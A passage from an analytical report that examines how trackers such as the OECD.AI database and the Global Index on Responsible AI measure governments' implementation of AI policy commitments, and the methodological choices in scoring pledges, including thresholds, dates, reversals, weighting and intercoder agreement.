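OECD staff explained in comments on a draft of the study that a contact point may not have complete information from all the agencies that work on AI, and that some countries report everything while others report much less. An official in a digital ministry could easily be unaware that the health ministry had ended a pilot project.

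### The OECD's reply and later evidence

The OECD replied that it might be too early to evaluate most of the initiatives, because governments had launched them in 2019 and 2020. Its staff also said they encourage countries to evaluate their own programmes and to plan what data they will need. Aaronson answered that some programmes had started decades earlier, leaving plenty of time to develop a method.

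The OECD's point about timing was fair in 2022, especially for strategies meant to change research or employment over many years. It is much weaker in late 2026, when programmes from 2019 and 2020 are six or seven years old. The OECD is also right that governments are responsible for evaluation, but its staff could check whether a link labelled as an evaluation leads to one, which would take a few minutes per entry.

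Aaronson suggested that OECD members review one another's main AI programmes, as they already do with development aid. Governments could also copy an American law that requires federal agencies to draw up an evaluation plan every year. Either would give contact points more substantial documents to link to.

More recent evidence shows some improvement, at least in Europe. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on a survey of all 27 EU countries, interviews with 23 of them and desk research. More than half of the governments said they had evaluated their national AI strategies, but relatively few had published the results. Only 12 had a dedicated budget for their strategy.

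These figures are compatible with Aaronson's, because the survey asked about one strategy per country and she examined every kind of initiative. They suggest that by 2024 governments were assessing their strategies more often than her four cases implied. But outsiders still cannot check most of these assessments, and the OECD found that few governments had commissioned external assessments.

Some countries keep detailed records. OECD (2025) reports that Austria tracks 65 measures in its AI plan and had completed 55 (85%), while Spain reviews its projects every quarter and reports to its cabinet each year. Austria's completion rate is good evidence of implementation, but it does not show whether the measures helped anyone. Malta assessed the impact of its strategy but did not publish the results.

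Aaronson's study may now be harder to repeat using the database alone. She relied on a label showing which initiatives governments said they had evaluated, and the British entry from 2026 displays no such label. If that entry is typical, restoring the label and requiring a working link would be an easy improvement.

### The OECD's reports on the Principles

The OECD has also used the database to report on how governments carry out the Principles. According to the OECD, the first report, in 2021, drew on the database and on expert meetings held between February 2020 and April 2021. A second reviewed the initiatives that governments had reported by May 2023, covering national strategies, the bodies that oversee them and different approaches to regulation.

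These reports help readers see patterns across thousands of pages of national policy. But because both use the database, an error in an entry could appear in either, and agreement between them would not be independent confirmation. Any finding that most governments are implementing the Principles needs the same caution if it relies on the initiatives they filed under that heading.

In February 2026 the OECD added a more quantitative measure, the OECD.AI Index. OECD (2026) presents it as a way to measure countries' AI capabilities and to track how far they have implemented the recommendation. The index combines 28 indicators in the five areas of government policy. According to the OECD's foreword, it covers OECD members, so it leaves out the nine other governments that adhere to the Principles.

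Combining capability and implementation in one score makes the result harder to interpret. If private companies build large data centres in a country, its computing capacity rises even if the government has done nothing. A government that spends heavily to catch up could still rank below a richer one that has done little since 2019. The index also fills in missing data with estimates, so readers comparing countries with similar scores should check how many of the values were observed.

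### The AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD announced the AI Policy Toolkit in June 2026. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as a guide for turning principles into policy. The toolkit has a questionnaire about a country's existing policies and an AI-assisted search for examples from elsewhere. Fact sheets on how to carry out each kind of policy are due later.

The questionnaire covers six subjects, including governance, data, skills and computing power. If a ministry's answers on governance show that the country has an AI strategy and a national AI body but no formal oversight, the search offers examples of oversight arrangements, starting with countries in the same UN regional group. The ministry can open the original documents and ask a chatbot how the arrangements are funded or who they report to. The chatbot shows the relevant pages beside each answer.

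Officials who helped design the toolkit did not want it to rank countries or enforce compliance with a single standard, so the OECD calls it a guide, not a compliance audit. Its answer options are "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" and "Yes/Implemented". Grouping "no" with "don't know" does little harm to a ministry looking for gaps, but it would be a serious flaw in a tracker, because an official who has never heard of a programme would give the same answer as one who knows it does not exist. The Stanford researchers who checked American AI orders recorded those two findings separately, and "not known" was their largest category.

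The search has a similar limit. Three AI models judge whether each document is relevant to the policy in question, and OECD analysts review the uncertain cases. A decree creating an oversight body could pass this test even if the body never opened. The OECD also left out of the first questionnaire any policy for which its collection had no relevant example, so the questionnaire won't prompt governments to consider those policies.

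The toolkit could still help with implementation. Officials from several regions told the OECD in interviews that carrying out a strategy was harder than drafting it. A small ministry can save months of work by finding another country's working rules and the name of the office responsible for them.

### What an entry can be used for

The database is good for finding policies and comparing the instruments governments choose. Someone drafting guidelines for civil servants can look up what several countries have issued and read the originals. A researcher can use the entries as a list of leads, then look elsewhere for each policy's budget, staff and output, which the entries usually lack.

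Counting entries is much less informative because they differ so much in size. The OECD's current listing has one entry each for Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026, an ordinance from the municipality of Escobar, a Turkish tool for marking exams and an app that summarises meetings. In 2022 Colombia and Turkey were among the governments with the most initiatives, which probably reflected how thoroughly they reported as well as how much they did.

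Counts of policies on a single theme are also unreliable. Aaronson found 41 initiatives with words such as "trustworthy", "responsible" or "ethical" in their titles, while the OECD listed 170 under its principles for trustworthy AI. Her count missed relevant policies whose titles lacked such words, including Canada's directive on automated decisions. The OECD's count depends on how officials classified their own work.

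A missing entry is also poor evidence that a government has done nothing. Only Argentina and Egypt had listed their part in UNESCO's work on an agreement on AI ethics, although many other countries took part. Only Chile, New Zealand and Singapore had listed trade agreements with provisions on AI. A tracker that treated these gaps as inaction would have marked down dozens of governments that had acted but not reported it.

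Databases compiled without government submissions avoid some of these problems. White & Case's lawyers decide what to include in the firm's AI Watch tracker, so a ministry cannot improve its record by sending in more projects. But the tracker is narrower than the OECD database, concentrating on laws and regulations, and it is not always up to date. Its page on the OECD discusses documents from 2025 but still gives the number of adhering governments as of July 2021.

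Independent projects can also run out of money or staff. *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, an online catalogue of such projects, notes that AlgorithmWatch's collection of more than 160 ethical guidelines went dormant in 2024. It also finds that trackers generally provide little information on penalties and compliance rates. The OECD has permanent staff and a contact in each participating government, so it is well placed to collect this information if its members agree to supply it.

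## The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI also tracks national policies, but it relies on local researchers to find the evidence instead of asking governments to submit it. The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, Financial Nigeria reported. It compares 135 countries across 17 areas of AI policy, from children's rights to public procurement, and gives each country a score out of 100.

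The index's framework draws on a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published in 2021, rather than on summit promises. The methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), matches the indicators to the recommendation's principles and policy areas. Two policy areas have no indicator, including international cooperation, a central subject of the AI summits. Most of the promises the index can test are ones governments have made in their own laws and strategies.

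### What the researchers looked for

More than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators worked on the second edition. They looked for public evidence of what governments did between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025. They assessed 376 frameworks (laws, regulations, strategies and guidelines), 828 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives, and recorded 68,138 data points.

A coordinator or supervisor checked each country's submission, then an independent reviewer assessed both the evidence and the coding, and a central team looked for inconsistencies between countries. The project archived the web pages and documents it used, so the evidence remains available if a government deletes a page. Governments had no say in whether the index covered them. The project chose countries where it had partners and could recruit a suitable researcher, so the 135 countries are not a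 random sample. Its main funders were public bodies in Canada and the United Kingdom, two countries that the index scores.

For each policy area, the researchers first looked for a framework and then for government action to carry it out, such as an oversight body, a budget line, an audit, a public register of AI systems or a training programme. They recorded an implementation gap only if they found a framework but no such action, so a single action was enough for them not to record a gap.

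The Gambia has a policy to protect children and vulnerable people online, which covers harms that AI makes worse. In January 2025 it launched a national campaign against misinformation, which the index's report presents as complementing the policy. The campaign is evidence of activity, but it does not show whether fewer Gambians were deceived. A permanent regulator with its own staff would have closed the gap between policy and action in the same way.

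### What the 55% counts

In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, which reports the index's results, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework. The share was 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South, terms they use for the UN's groups of developed and developing economies.

A case is one policy area in one country, so a single law can count as several cases. Peru's 2025 AI decree, for example, covers 13 policy areas and counts as 13 cases. With 135 countries and 17 areas, there are 2,295 possible cases, and the published shares imply that 963 had an adopted framework. About 530 of these had evidence of implementation, which is 23% of all possible cases.

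The 55% therefore leaves out every policy area in which a government has adopted nothing, including all 17 areas in 31 countries. As a result, a government that adopts a broad strategy and carries out half of it lowers the average, while a government that has adopted nothing doesn't, even though it has done less.

The actions counted in the 55% are often modest. Of the 104 countries with at least one framework, 70 had held training courses or workshops to implement one. Only 28 had an independent oversight body, 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Adams and colleagues argue that courses cannot replace lasting institutions, and their figures suggest that the 55% indicates activity rather than the share of promises kept.

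Recent commitments, however, lower the measured share of cases with some implementation. Peru's decree appeared on 9 September 2025, three weeks before the researchers' cut-off date, and Colombia's directive on disclosing the algorithms that public bodies use is dated 30 September, the cut-off date. Neither government had enough time to show results. The researchers also did not count unpublished work, so the true share is probably higher than 55%.

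Results also differ widely by subject. Transparency is the most common area for rules, with frameworks in 58% of countries, but the researchers found no implementation in 60% of those cases. Only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose their own algorithmic systems, the lowest share for any area. Fifty-five countries have a framework on children's rights, and 27 of them show implementation. Far more countries, 106, have some framework or initiative on AI literacy. Governments may find literacy programs easier to adopt because, although they cost money, they don't restrict anyone or expose the government to criticism as disclosure rules do.

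### Binding rules by region

The table shows how many cases in each region have a binding framework, a non-binding one or none. The last column leaves out cases without a framework. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Region | Countries | Binding | Non-binding | No framework | Binding share of existing frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 39 | 5% | 16% | 79% | 23% |
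| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 8% | 32% | 59% | 20% |
| Caribbean | 8 | 2% | 10% | 88% | 18% |
| Europe | 32 | 46% | 26% | 29% | 64% |
| Middle East | 10 | 3% | 46% | 51% | 6% |
| Northern America | 2 | 56% | 26% | 18% | 68% |
| South and Central America | 14 | 15% | 29% | 56% | 34% |

The report's main comparison covers only cases with some framework, of which 58% are binding in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. This understates the gap between the two groups, because southern countries are also much more likely to have no framework at all. In Africa, for example, 23% of cases with a framework have binding rules, but only 5% of all cases do.

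Europe's high share comes mostly from EU legislation. The Global Index on Responsible AI counts the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law as binding national frameworks in ten policy areas. The country table lists 20 EU members (the text gives 21), so at ten areas each, these three laws could account for 200 of the 249 binding cases in Europe and of about 384 worldwide. Crediting each member state is reasonable, but the 200 cases are not 200 separate decisions to regulate. EU countries also get credit for protecting workers through these laws, although the AI Act's rules on hiring software have been postponed.

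The figure for Northern America needs similar care because it covers only Canada and the United States, and neither has an economy-wide AI law. Much of their binding coverage probably consists of instructions to government departments, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions.

Counting documents instead of cases gives a higher non-binding share. The report classes 164 of 215 recent frameworks (76%) as non-binding, though elsewhere it gives 150 of 197, also 76%. Among cases, the share is about 60%. The 76% and 60% figures cover different periods, but much of the difference arises because one EU law counts as a single document and as dozens of cases.

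Two forewords to the report explain the shortage of binding rules in the Global South differently. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme stresses structural conditions such as financing, technical capacity and bargaining power, and warns against reading low implementation as a lack of ambition. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, argues that governments there must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot replace. He rejects the view that the South mainly lacks capacity, and cites Peru's decree as evidence that its governments can write strong law. The index records whether a rule is binding but not why a government chose a weaker one, so it can't settle this disagreement.

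### How a country gets its score

The calculation starts with 37 indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. Seventeen measure AI policy, five measure the involvement of civil society, and 15 measure what the index calls enabling conditions, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. The policy and civil society scores come from the researchers' own survey, and the rest come from other organisations' datasets.

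A country's policy score is higher if its framework is binding, covers more of the subject, or includes a plan and budget for implementation. Researchers can enter at most two frameworks for each policy area and three initiatives for each framework. A government therefore cannot gain an advantage by listing dozens of small projects, as it could in the OECD database.

The indicators belong to five dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Within each dimension, the indicators of each type are averaged and then combined:

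dimension score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions

The next step is a simple average of the five dimensions. The last step uses a 38th indicator, which records credible public evidence that the national government has used AI in unacceptable ways. Its categories include mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, discriminatory public services, and AI weapons or the use of AI in armed conflict.

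final score = average of the five dimensions × multiplier

The multiplier is 1 for a country with no documented case, 0.96 for one category of misuse, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more.

The Netherlands scores 81.60, 80.51, 72.25, 83.67 and 68.14 on the five dimensions, an average of 77.23. Its multiplier of 0.90 reduces this to 69.51. Norway averages 75.26 and has no documented case, so its score is not reduced and it ranks first. The next table shows the same calculation for the top seven countries, using the published dimension scores.

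| Country | Average of dimensions | Multiplier | Final score | Rank before | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 75.26 | 1 | 75.26 | 3 | 1 |
| Italy | 72.71 | 1 | 72.71 | 5 | 2 |
| Ireland | 71.39 | 1 | 71.39 | 7 | 3 |
| France | 75.61 | 0.93 | 70.32 | 2 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 77.23 | 0.90 | 69.51 | 1 | 5 |
| Germany | 74.17 | 0.93 | 68.98 | 4 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 72.33 | 0.93 | 67.27 | 6 | 7 |

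The same seven countries lead with or without the multiplier, but each of the top five changes position. The Netherlands scores higher than Norway on the policy indicators alone (76.5 to 71.2), so the ranking does not show that Norway has the world's best AI policies.

### How the penalty treats misuse

Including a penalty is defensible because a government that writes good rules and then uses AI to persecute people should not top a ranking of responsible AI. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of unacceptable uses in 35 of the 135 countries, and more than half of that evidence involved mass biometric surveillance.

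The penalty is crude, however. It depends on the number of categories of misuse, and the index records at most one case in each, so a second surveillance system doesn't lower a country's score any further. A benefits system that discriminates against some applicants counts as much as an AI weapon used in a war. The first category reduces the score by 4%, the fourth adds only one percentage point to the reduction, and no country can lose more than 10%. Adams and colleagues concede that the method "may not fully capture the scale or severity of such misuses", and that a government responsible for serious violations can still score fairly well.

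Because the multiplier is proportional, it also takes more points from countries that score well elsewhere. The Netherlands loses 7.7 points for four categories, while Myanmar loses about half a point for one because its score was already so low.

### Why public evidence favours open states

The published scores imply a multiplier of 0.90 for both China and the Netherlands, 0.96 for Saudi Arabia and Myanmar, and no penalty at all for Egypt and Turkmenistan. The Netherlands probably has a larger penalty than Myanmar because Dutch journalists, courts and campaigners can investigate the state and publish what they find, not because the Dutch government misuses AI in more ways than Myanmar's military rulers do.

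Adams and colleagues recognise this problem, which they call detection bias. They respond that the 35 countries are diverse enough to show that collecting such evidence is feasible. The list includes Belarus and China, so researchers can find some cases in closed states. But a fair comparison would require them to find cases at the same rate in closed states as in open ones, and the list does not show that they do.

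In the rest of the index, the reliance on public evidence helps open states. A ministry that publishes its budgets, consultations and audit reports gives researchers plenty to record, while equally good work that is not made public adds nothing to the score. Researchers can also count civil society initiatives only where groups are free enough to organise. These advantages affect up to 70% of the score before the penalty, and the penalty can remove at most a tenth of that score, so the index probably still favours open and well-documented countries overall. Adeleke and colleagues limited one source of bias by having researchers work from documents in the original languages, though the coding instructions and reviews were in English.

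### What a single score mixes together

New Zealand and Nigeria have almost identical scores, 45.81 and 45.93, for very different reasons.

| Country | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 51.18 | 26.94 | 41.76 | 45.93 |
| New Zealand | 29.94 | 25.05 | 84.48 | 45.81 |
| Tajikistan | 10.56 | 6.59 | 38.09 | 18.42 |
| Kosovo | 0 | 3.08 | 60.94 | 18.59 |

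Nigeria has done much more on AI policy than New Zealand, by the index's measure, but New Zealand makes up the difference with stronger general institutions. Kosovo scores zero on AI policy but finishes just above Tajikistan, which has some. Norway earns 28 points from enabling conditions alone, more than the Global South's average total score of 27.

Some of these conditions have little to do with anything a government has promised on AI. The ethics and sustainability dimension has four policy indicators and two enabling conditions, the rule of law and the share of energy from low-carbon sources. Each of the six makes up 3% of the score before the penalty, so a country's share of low-carbon energy can count for as much as its rules on transparent AI.

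The case for including data on wider institutions is that AI rules depend on them for enforcement. A right to challenge an automated decision, for example, means little without honest courts. Adeleke and colleagues argue that these institutions can support or constrain responsible AI. This is a good reason to publish the data beside the policy scores, but adding the two together is harder to justify, because a reader who sees a combined score of 45 can't tell whether the country has good AI policies or good courts.

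A country's score also depends more on breadth than on the force of any one law. South Korea, which passed a general AI law during the period covered, ranks 37th, while Japan, which has taken a softer approach, ranks 24th. Japan scores higher even on AI policy alone, by 48.66 to 42.45. The widest gap between them is in inclusion and diversity, where Japan leads by 26 points, so the result is consistent with the view that South Korea has stricter rules for developers.

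The average score of about 35 has the same limits and does not mean that governments have carried out 35% of their commitments. The average for the 17 policy indicators is lower, at 28. Adams and colleagues mostly report how many countries have a framework or an initiative, because scores depend on methodological choices that readers may not see. These counts are more useful than the scores for tracking implementation, especially since anyone can download and check the evidence for each country.

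They also describe the index as a measure of publicly verifiable conditions, not a complete account of a country's AI activity. It does not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of technology companies, so a country could score well while companies there sold the kinds of systems its laws were meant to prevent.

### Comparing the 2024 and 2026 editions

The first edition covered 138 countries and 19 themes, with evidence from November 2021 to November 2023, according to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). A country's overall score in that edition is not comparable with its 2026 score because the project changed both the evidence and the way it calculates the score.

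A government that did nothing between the 2024 and 2026 editions could still have gained or lost points because the scoring changed. The 2024 edition used general conditions such as the rule of law to adjust the other scores, while the 2026 edition included them in the total. The 2026 edition also stopped giving credit for the work of universities and companies, to reduce the burden on researchers. The 2024 edition treated a draft law as a government action, but the 2026 edition can treat an active draft as a framework.

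Adeleke and colleagues therefore compare only simple facts, such as whether a framework exists, whether it is binding, and whether the government has at least one initiative. They matched 13 of the 17 policy areas to themes from the first edition and reclassified older evidence where definitions had changed. The other four areas, including environmental impact and disclosure of government algorithms, have no earlier counterpart in this comparison.

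On this basis, the average number of areas with a framework rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. Adams and colleagues report these as increases of 83% and 35%. The southern percentage is larger because the South started from a lower base. The average northern country added more areas, about three compared with two, so the gap between the groups widened.

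Binding rules spread much less evenly. The 130 countries that appear in both editions made 76 gains in enforceability, 67 of them in northern countries. The EU AI Act alone produced 51 of the 76.

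## Why implementation is hard to score

Researchers for the Global Index changed their scoring rules between editions, so a government's score could change even if its policies did not. Anyone who scores AI commitments makes similar choices, starting with which statements to include, and these can affect a score as much as a year of government action.

### Deciding what counts as a commitment

On 20 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had reached an agreement in Shenzhen on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He also said, more narrowly, that "no major military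 operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Suppose a general orders an offensive, during which a drone picks out and destroys a truck without an operator's approval. The drone's strike would break the agreement in Bessent's first version but not in the second.

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi calling on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. It does use the word "agreed" for a plan to map out next steps in the relationship. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government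 had explained how the understanding would work.

An earlier understanding is much better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that a White House statement included the agreement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. A text from only one government is weaker evidence of an agreement. After a summit in May 2026, the White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, but Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that China had not confirmed the figure.

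Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. But Bessent was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, and both countries had declined to join a written declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A tracker should record the Shenzhen understanding as one side's oral report, with the exact words and date, and exclude it from the commitments used to calculate a rate of fulfilment until a Chinese text confirms it.

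Two written versions of the same commitment can also disagree. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". A meeting in October would satisfy the American text but not the Chinese one. A lenient coder might also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November, while a stricter one would look for a session of the dialogue itself.

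### Splitting a sentence into promises

The September announcement also included a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. A coder could count the dialogue and the channel as one commitment to communicate or as two.

Suppose governments promise to hold a dialogue and open a communication channel, and the dialogue meets on time but the channel never opens. If the coder counts this as two commitments, the governments score 50% for keeping one and breaking the other. If the coder counts it as one, a strict rule gives 0% because part of the promise was not kept, while a lenient rule gives 100% because the governments are communicating.

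How a text is split into commitments also determines the total. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) counts 653 commitments from that summit, more than four times as many as the G7 Research Group later found in the texts from Kananaskis. Much of the difference comes from the length of the texts, so leaders did not necessarily promise four times as much. The group scored 20 of the 653. Two of those 20, and so a tenth of the summit's overall score, apparently came from a single sentence, in which leaders said they would work towards creating good jobs and improving gender equality in the labour market.

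A reasonable rule is to split a sentence wherever a government could do one part without the other. Good jobs and gender equality would then count as separate promises, since a country can create well-paid jobs that go mostly to men. The tracker should still note which promises come from the same sentence, so readers can see when a few lines of a long communiqué have a large effect on the result.

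### Interpreting "work towards"

A promise to work towards a goal could require making an effort, making progress or reaching the goal. For example, a government might promise to work towards good jobs and set up a retraining scheme, but a recession then lowers average job quality over the following year. The government has kept its promise if only effort was required, but not if progress was, even though the scheme may have prevented a worse decline.

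Hazra and Bisagni score each of the two "work towards" promises from Hiroshima at 94%. Seven of the eight members received full marks on each promise. Japan lost marks on jobs, and the EU lost marks on gender equality. The assessment covered just under a year, which is too short for most labour policies to change national figures, so scores this high make more sense as a measure of effort.

Reading a commitment as a promise of effort rather than results is usually fairer, because governments control their own actions but only influence the results. But almost any government department makes some effort towards its goals each year, so a coder who accepts all of it will rarely find a broken promise. Requiring an action that is new, or larger than before, would make the test stricter without holding a government responsible for the effects of a recession. Coders should write the rule down before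 anyone looks at the evidence, since a coder who has already read about a friendly government's retraining scheme may be tempted to choose the reading under which it counts as fulfilling the commitment.

### Setting the threshold

Coders have to decide how much action counts as implementation. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to name two kinds of national authority, one to oversee the bodies that certify products and one to police the market. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a report by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, found that only three member states had designated both. Some others had made partial progress, which coders could score as a partial success or as a missed legal duty.

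A government's score can depend heavily on the threshold for counting a pledge as implemented. Suppose a government has made ten pledges on AI. It has programmes in operation for four, has announced programmes for five others but not started work on them, and has done nothing about the last. It scores nine out of ten if announcing a programme is enough, but four out of ten if the programme must be in operation.

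| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any action counts | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| −1 for no action, 0 for an announcement, +1 for an operating programme | Mean of 0.3, converted to a percentage | 65% |
| Only an operating programme counts | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The middle row uses the G7 Research Group's conversion, in which a mean of 0 becomes 50%. The five announcements therefore earn half marks, which is why the score is well above the share of programmes in operation.

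All three scores correctly describe the same government. The 90% is the share of promises it has not ignored, and the 40% is the share that have led to actual work. A newspaper that reported either one as the share of promises kept would mislead its readers.

### Finding and checking the evidence

Evidence is often missing. For example, Aaronson could obtain evaluations for only four of the 814 entries in the OECD database. A coder who finds no evidence has to choose between "no action" and "not known". If the coder in the invented example treats the pledge without action as unknown and leaves it out, the scores rise to 100%, 72% and 44%, although the government has done nothing more.

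Secondary sources can also introduce errors. The Takshashila Institution reports that the US and the EU did not sign key agreements at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The list of signatories shows that the EU did endorse the summit statement; the US and the United Kingdom refused. A coder who relied on the report would record the wrong position for the EU, and another tracker might then copy the mistake.

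*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a system that compares promises by Greek ministers with the laws Greece then enacted. Most earlier systems relied on news articles or databases compiled afterwards. Checking the laws themselves is a good way to tell whether a promise became law, but it can't show whether the new law has a budget, staff or any effect. The method would therefore suit a promise to legislate on AI better than a promise to open a testing laboratory.

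### Choosing the date

Promises take time to carry out, so the same promises can get very different scores depending on when someone checks. Hazra and Bisagni's report includes three rounds of historical scores for the G7's 2019 Biarritz summit.

| Member | First interim score | Second interim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 36% | 55% | 60% |
| United States | 53% | 60% | 64% |
| Germany | 74% | 88% | 93% |
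| Average of all members | 62% | 75% | 79% |

A reader who saw Italy's first score might have concluded that the country was breaking most of its promises. Much of the later rise probably came from work that was still under way at the time of the first score, although analysts may also have found actions they had missed.

Scores also depend on the date from which actions count. The G7 Research Group counts actions from the day after a summit. If a government launches an AI skills programme the week before, so that its leader has something to announce at the summit, the launch earns no credit. It would earn credit a week after the summit, even if officials had planned the programme for years. A tracker can reduce this problem by recording when the government first budgeted for the programme as well as when the programme began.

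Each entry also needs the date of the latest check, because "operating, checked in March 2025" remains true after a programme closes.

### Handling reversals

Now suppose that the invented government closes one of its four operating programmes.

| Rule | Before the closure | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Any action counts | 90% | 90% |
| Three-point scale, with the closed programme at 0 | 65% | 60% |
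| Three-point scale, with the closed programme at −1 | 65% | 55% |
| Only an operating programme counts | 40% | 30% |

Under the most generous rule, closing the programme doesn't change the score, because the government did once act on the pledge. On the three-point scale, a coder might choose 0 because the programme ran for part of the period, or −1 because the government acted against its promise. If the coder chooses −1, a government that built a programme, hired 40 people and then dismissed them gets the same score as one that never started.

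The G7 group's rules allowed the United States to receive full marks for 2024 after President Trump had revoked an important AI order. Name changes also make scoring harder. Several renamed safety institutes continued much of their earlier testing, so a tracker that counted every new name as a closure would exaggerate how far states had retreated from their commitments.

Governments can also reverse a measure before it takes effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced American technology. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before it was implemented, according to the Takshashila Institution. The rule would never have appeared in a tracker of operating programmes, but it might remain in a tracker of announcements long after its withdrawal. The clearest record would show when the rule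 was issued and withdrawn, and note that it was never applied.

### Combining the scores

Adding scores together requires deciding how much weight to give each pledge. Most trackers weight them equally, which makes the result depend on how coders split the text. If a coder divides one of the invented government's four operating pledges into four smaller ones, the total rises from ten pledges to 13 and the number in operation from four to seven. The share in operation then rises from 40% to 54%.

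Choosing explicit weights, as the Global Index does, still requires judgement, since different weights would produce a different ranking. The Takshashila Institution scores the US, the EU, China and India from 0 to 10 on five subjects, acknowledging "some subjectivity" and giving its reasons in words. A reader can argue with those reasons but has no written rule for distinguishing a 6 from a 7.

Publishing the separate scores is more useful than refining the average. Hazra and Bisagni's overall result for Hiroshima is 96%, and their table lists all 160 individual scores, one for each of eight members on 20 promises. Of these, 146 are +1, 14 are 0 and none are −1, so the analysts found no member failing on any promise. That is surprising for promises on subjects as hard as forced labour and synthetic drugs, and a reader who saw only the average would miss it.

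### How often two coders agree

The usual check on this judgement is to have two coders score the same promises. Raw agreement, the share of promises they score the same way, can be misleading. If almost every promise gets the same score, even two careless coders will agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

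A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each mark 90 of 100 pledges as kept, and their ratings match on 90 of the 100. By chance alone, they would both choose "kept" for 81% of pledges (0.9 × 0.9) and "not kept" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%.

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The low figure reflects disagreement about which pledges were broken. The coders agree that 85 pledges were kept and that five were not. Each coder marks ten as not kept, but the other agrees on only half of them. If each had marked 50 pledges as kept, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement of 90% would have given a kappa of 0.80.

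Because 91% of the Hiroshima scores are +1, someone who gave every member full marks without reading any evidence would match the published scores 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Two analysts who each assigned +1 at random 91% of the time would agree on 84% of the scores. Without double scoring, there is no way to tell how much more often than that the group's analysts would agree.

Kappa can be low when one category dominates, even if coders agree on nearly every case. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI agents, reports kappas of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for three coding decisions and recommends reading kappa alongside raw agreement. For a tracker, the most useful addition is a list of the promises on which coders disagreed.

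### What election pledges and legal experts show

Political scientists have long faced similar problems in checking whether parties keep their election promises. The largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017), covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Researchers in this field usually count only pledges specific enough to check whether the action or outcome occurred. They then score all of these instead of choosing about 20, so their results do not depend on a small selection.

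Even trained people struggle to code political texts consistently. In a 2016 study by Kenneth Benoit and colleagues, coders sorted sentences from British party manifestos by subject and political position. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which reused their data, reports an average agreement of 0.45 among the original coders, where 1 means identical codes throughout. Judging whether a party kept a specific promise is a different task, and clear rules for what counts as a pledge should make it easier. But many AI declarations are closer to the general language of a manifesto than to a testable pledge.

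Legal experts also disagree when they rate compliance. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated how well the AI system described in each document complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was moderate, about 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two coders. The researchers considered this too low for strong conclusions. One expert consistently gave lower ratings than the others and another gave higher ones, and leaving both out raised the figure to 0.79.

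A tracker should be reluctant to do the same, because the strict expert may have read the law correctly. A better approach would be for the two experts to discuss a few cases, find out where their standards differ, and write the agreed standard into the rules. But the experts in this test disagreed even though they had the law and the documents in front of them, and coders of summit promises usually have to find the evidence first.

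### Language models as coders

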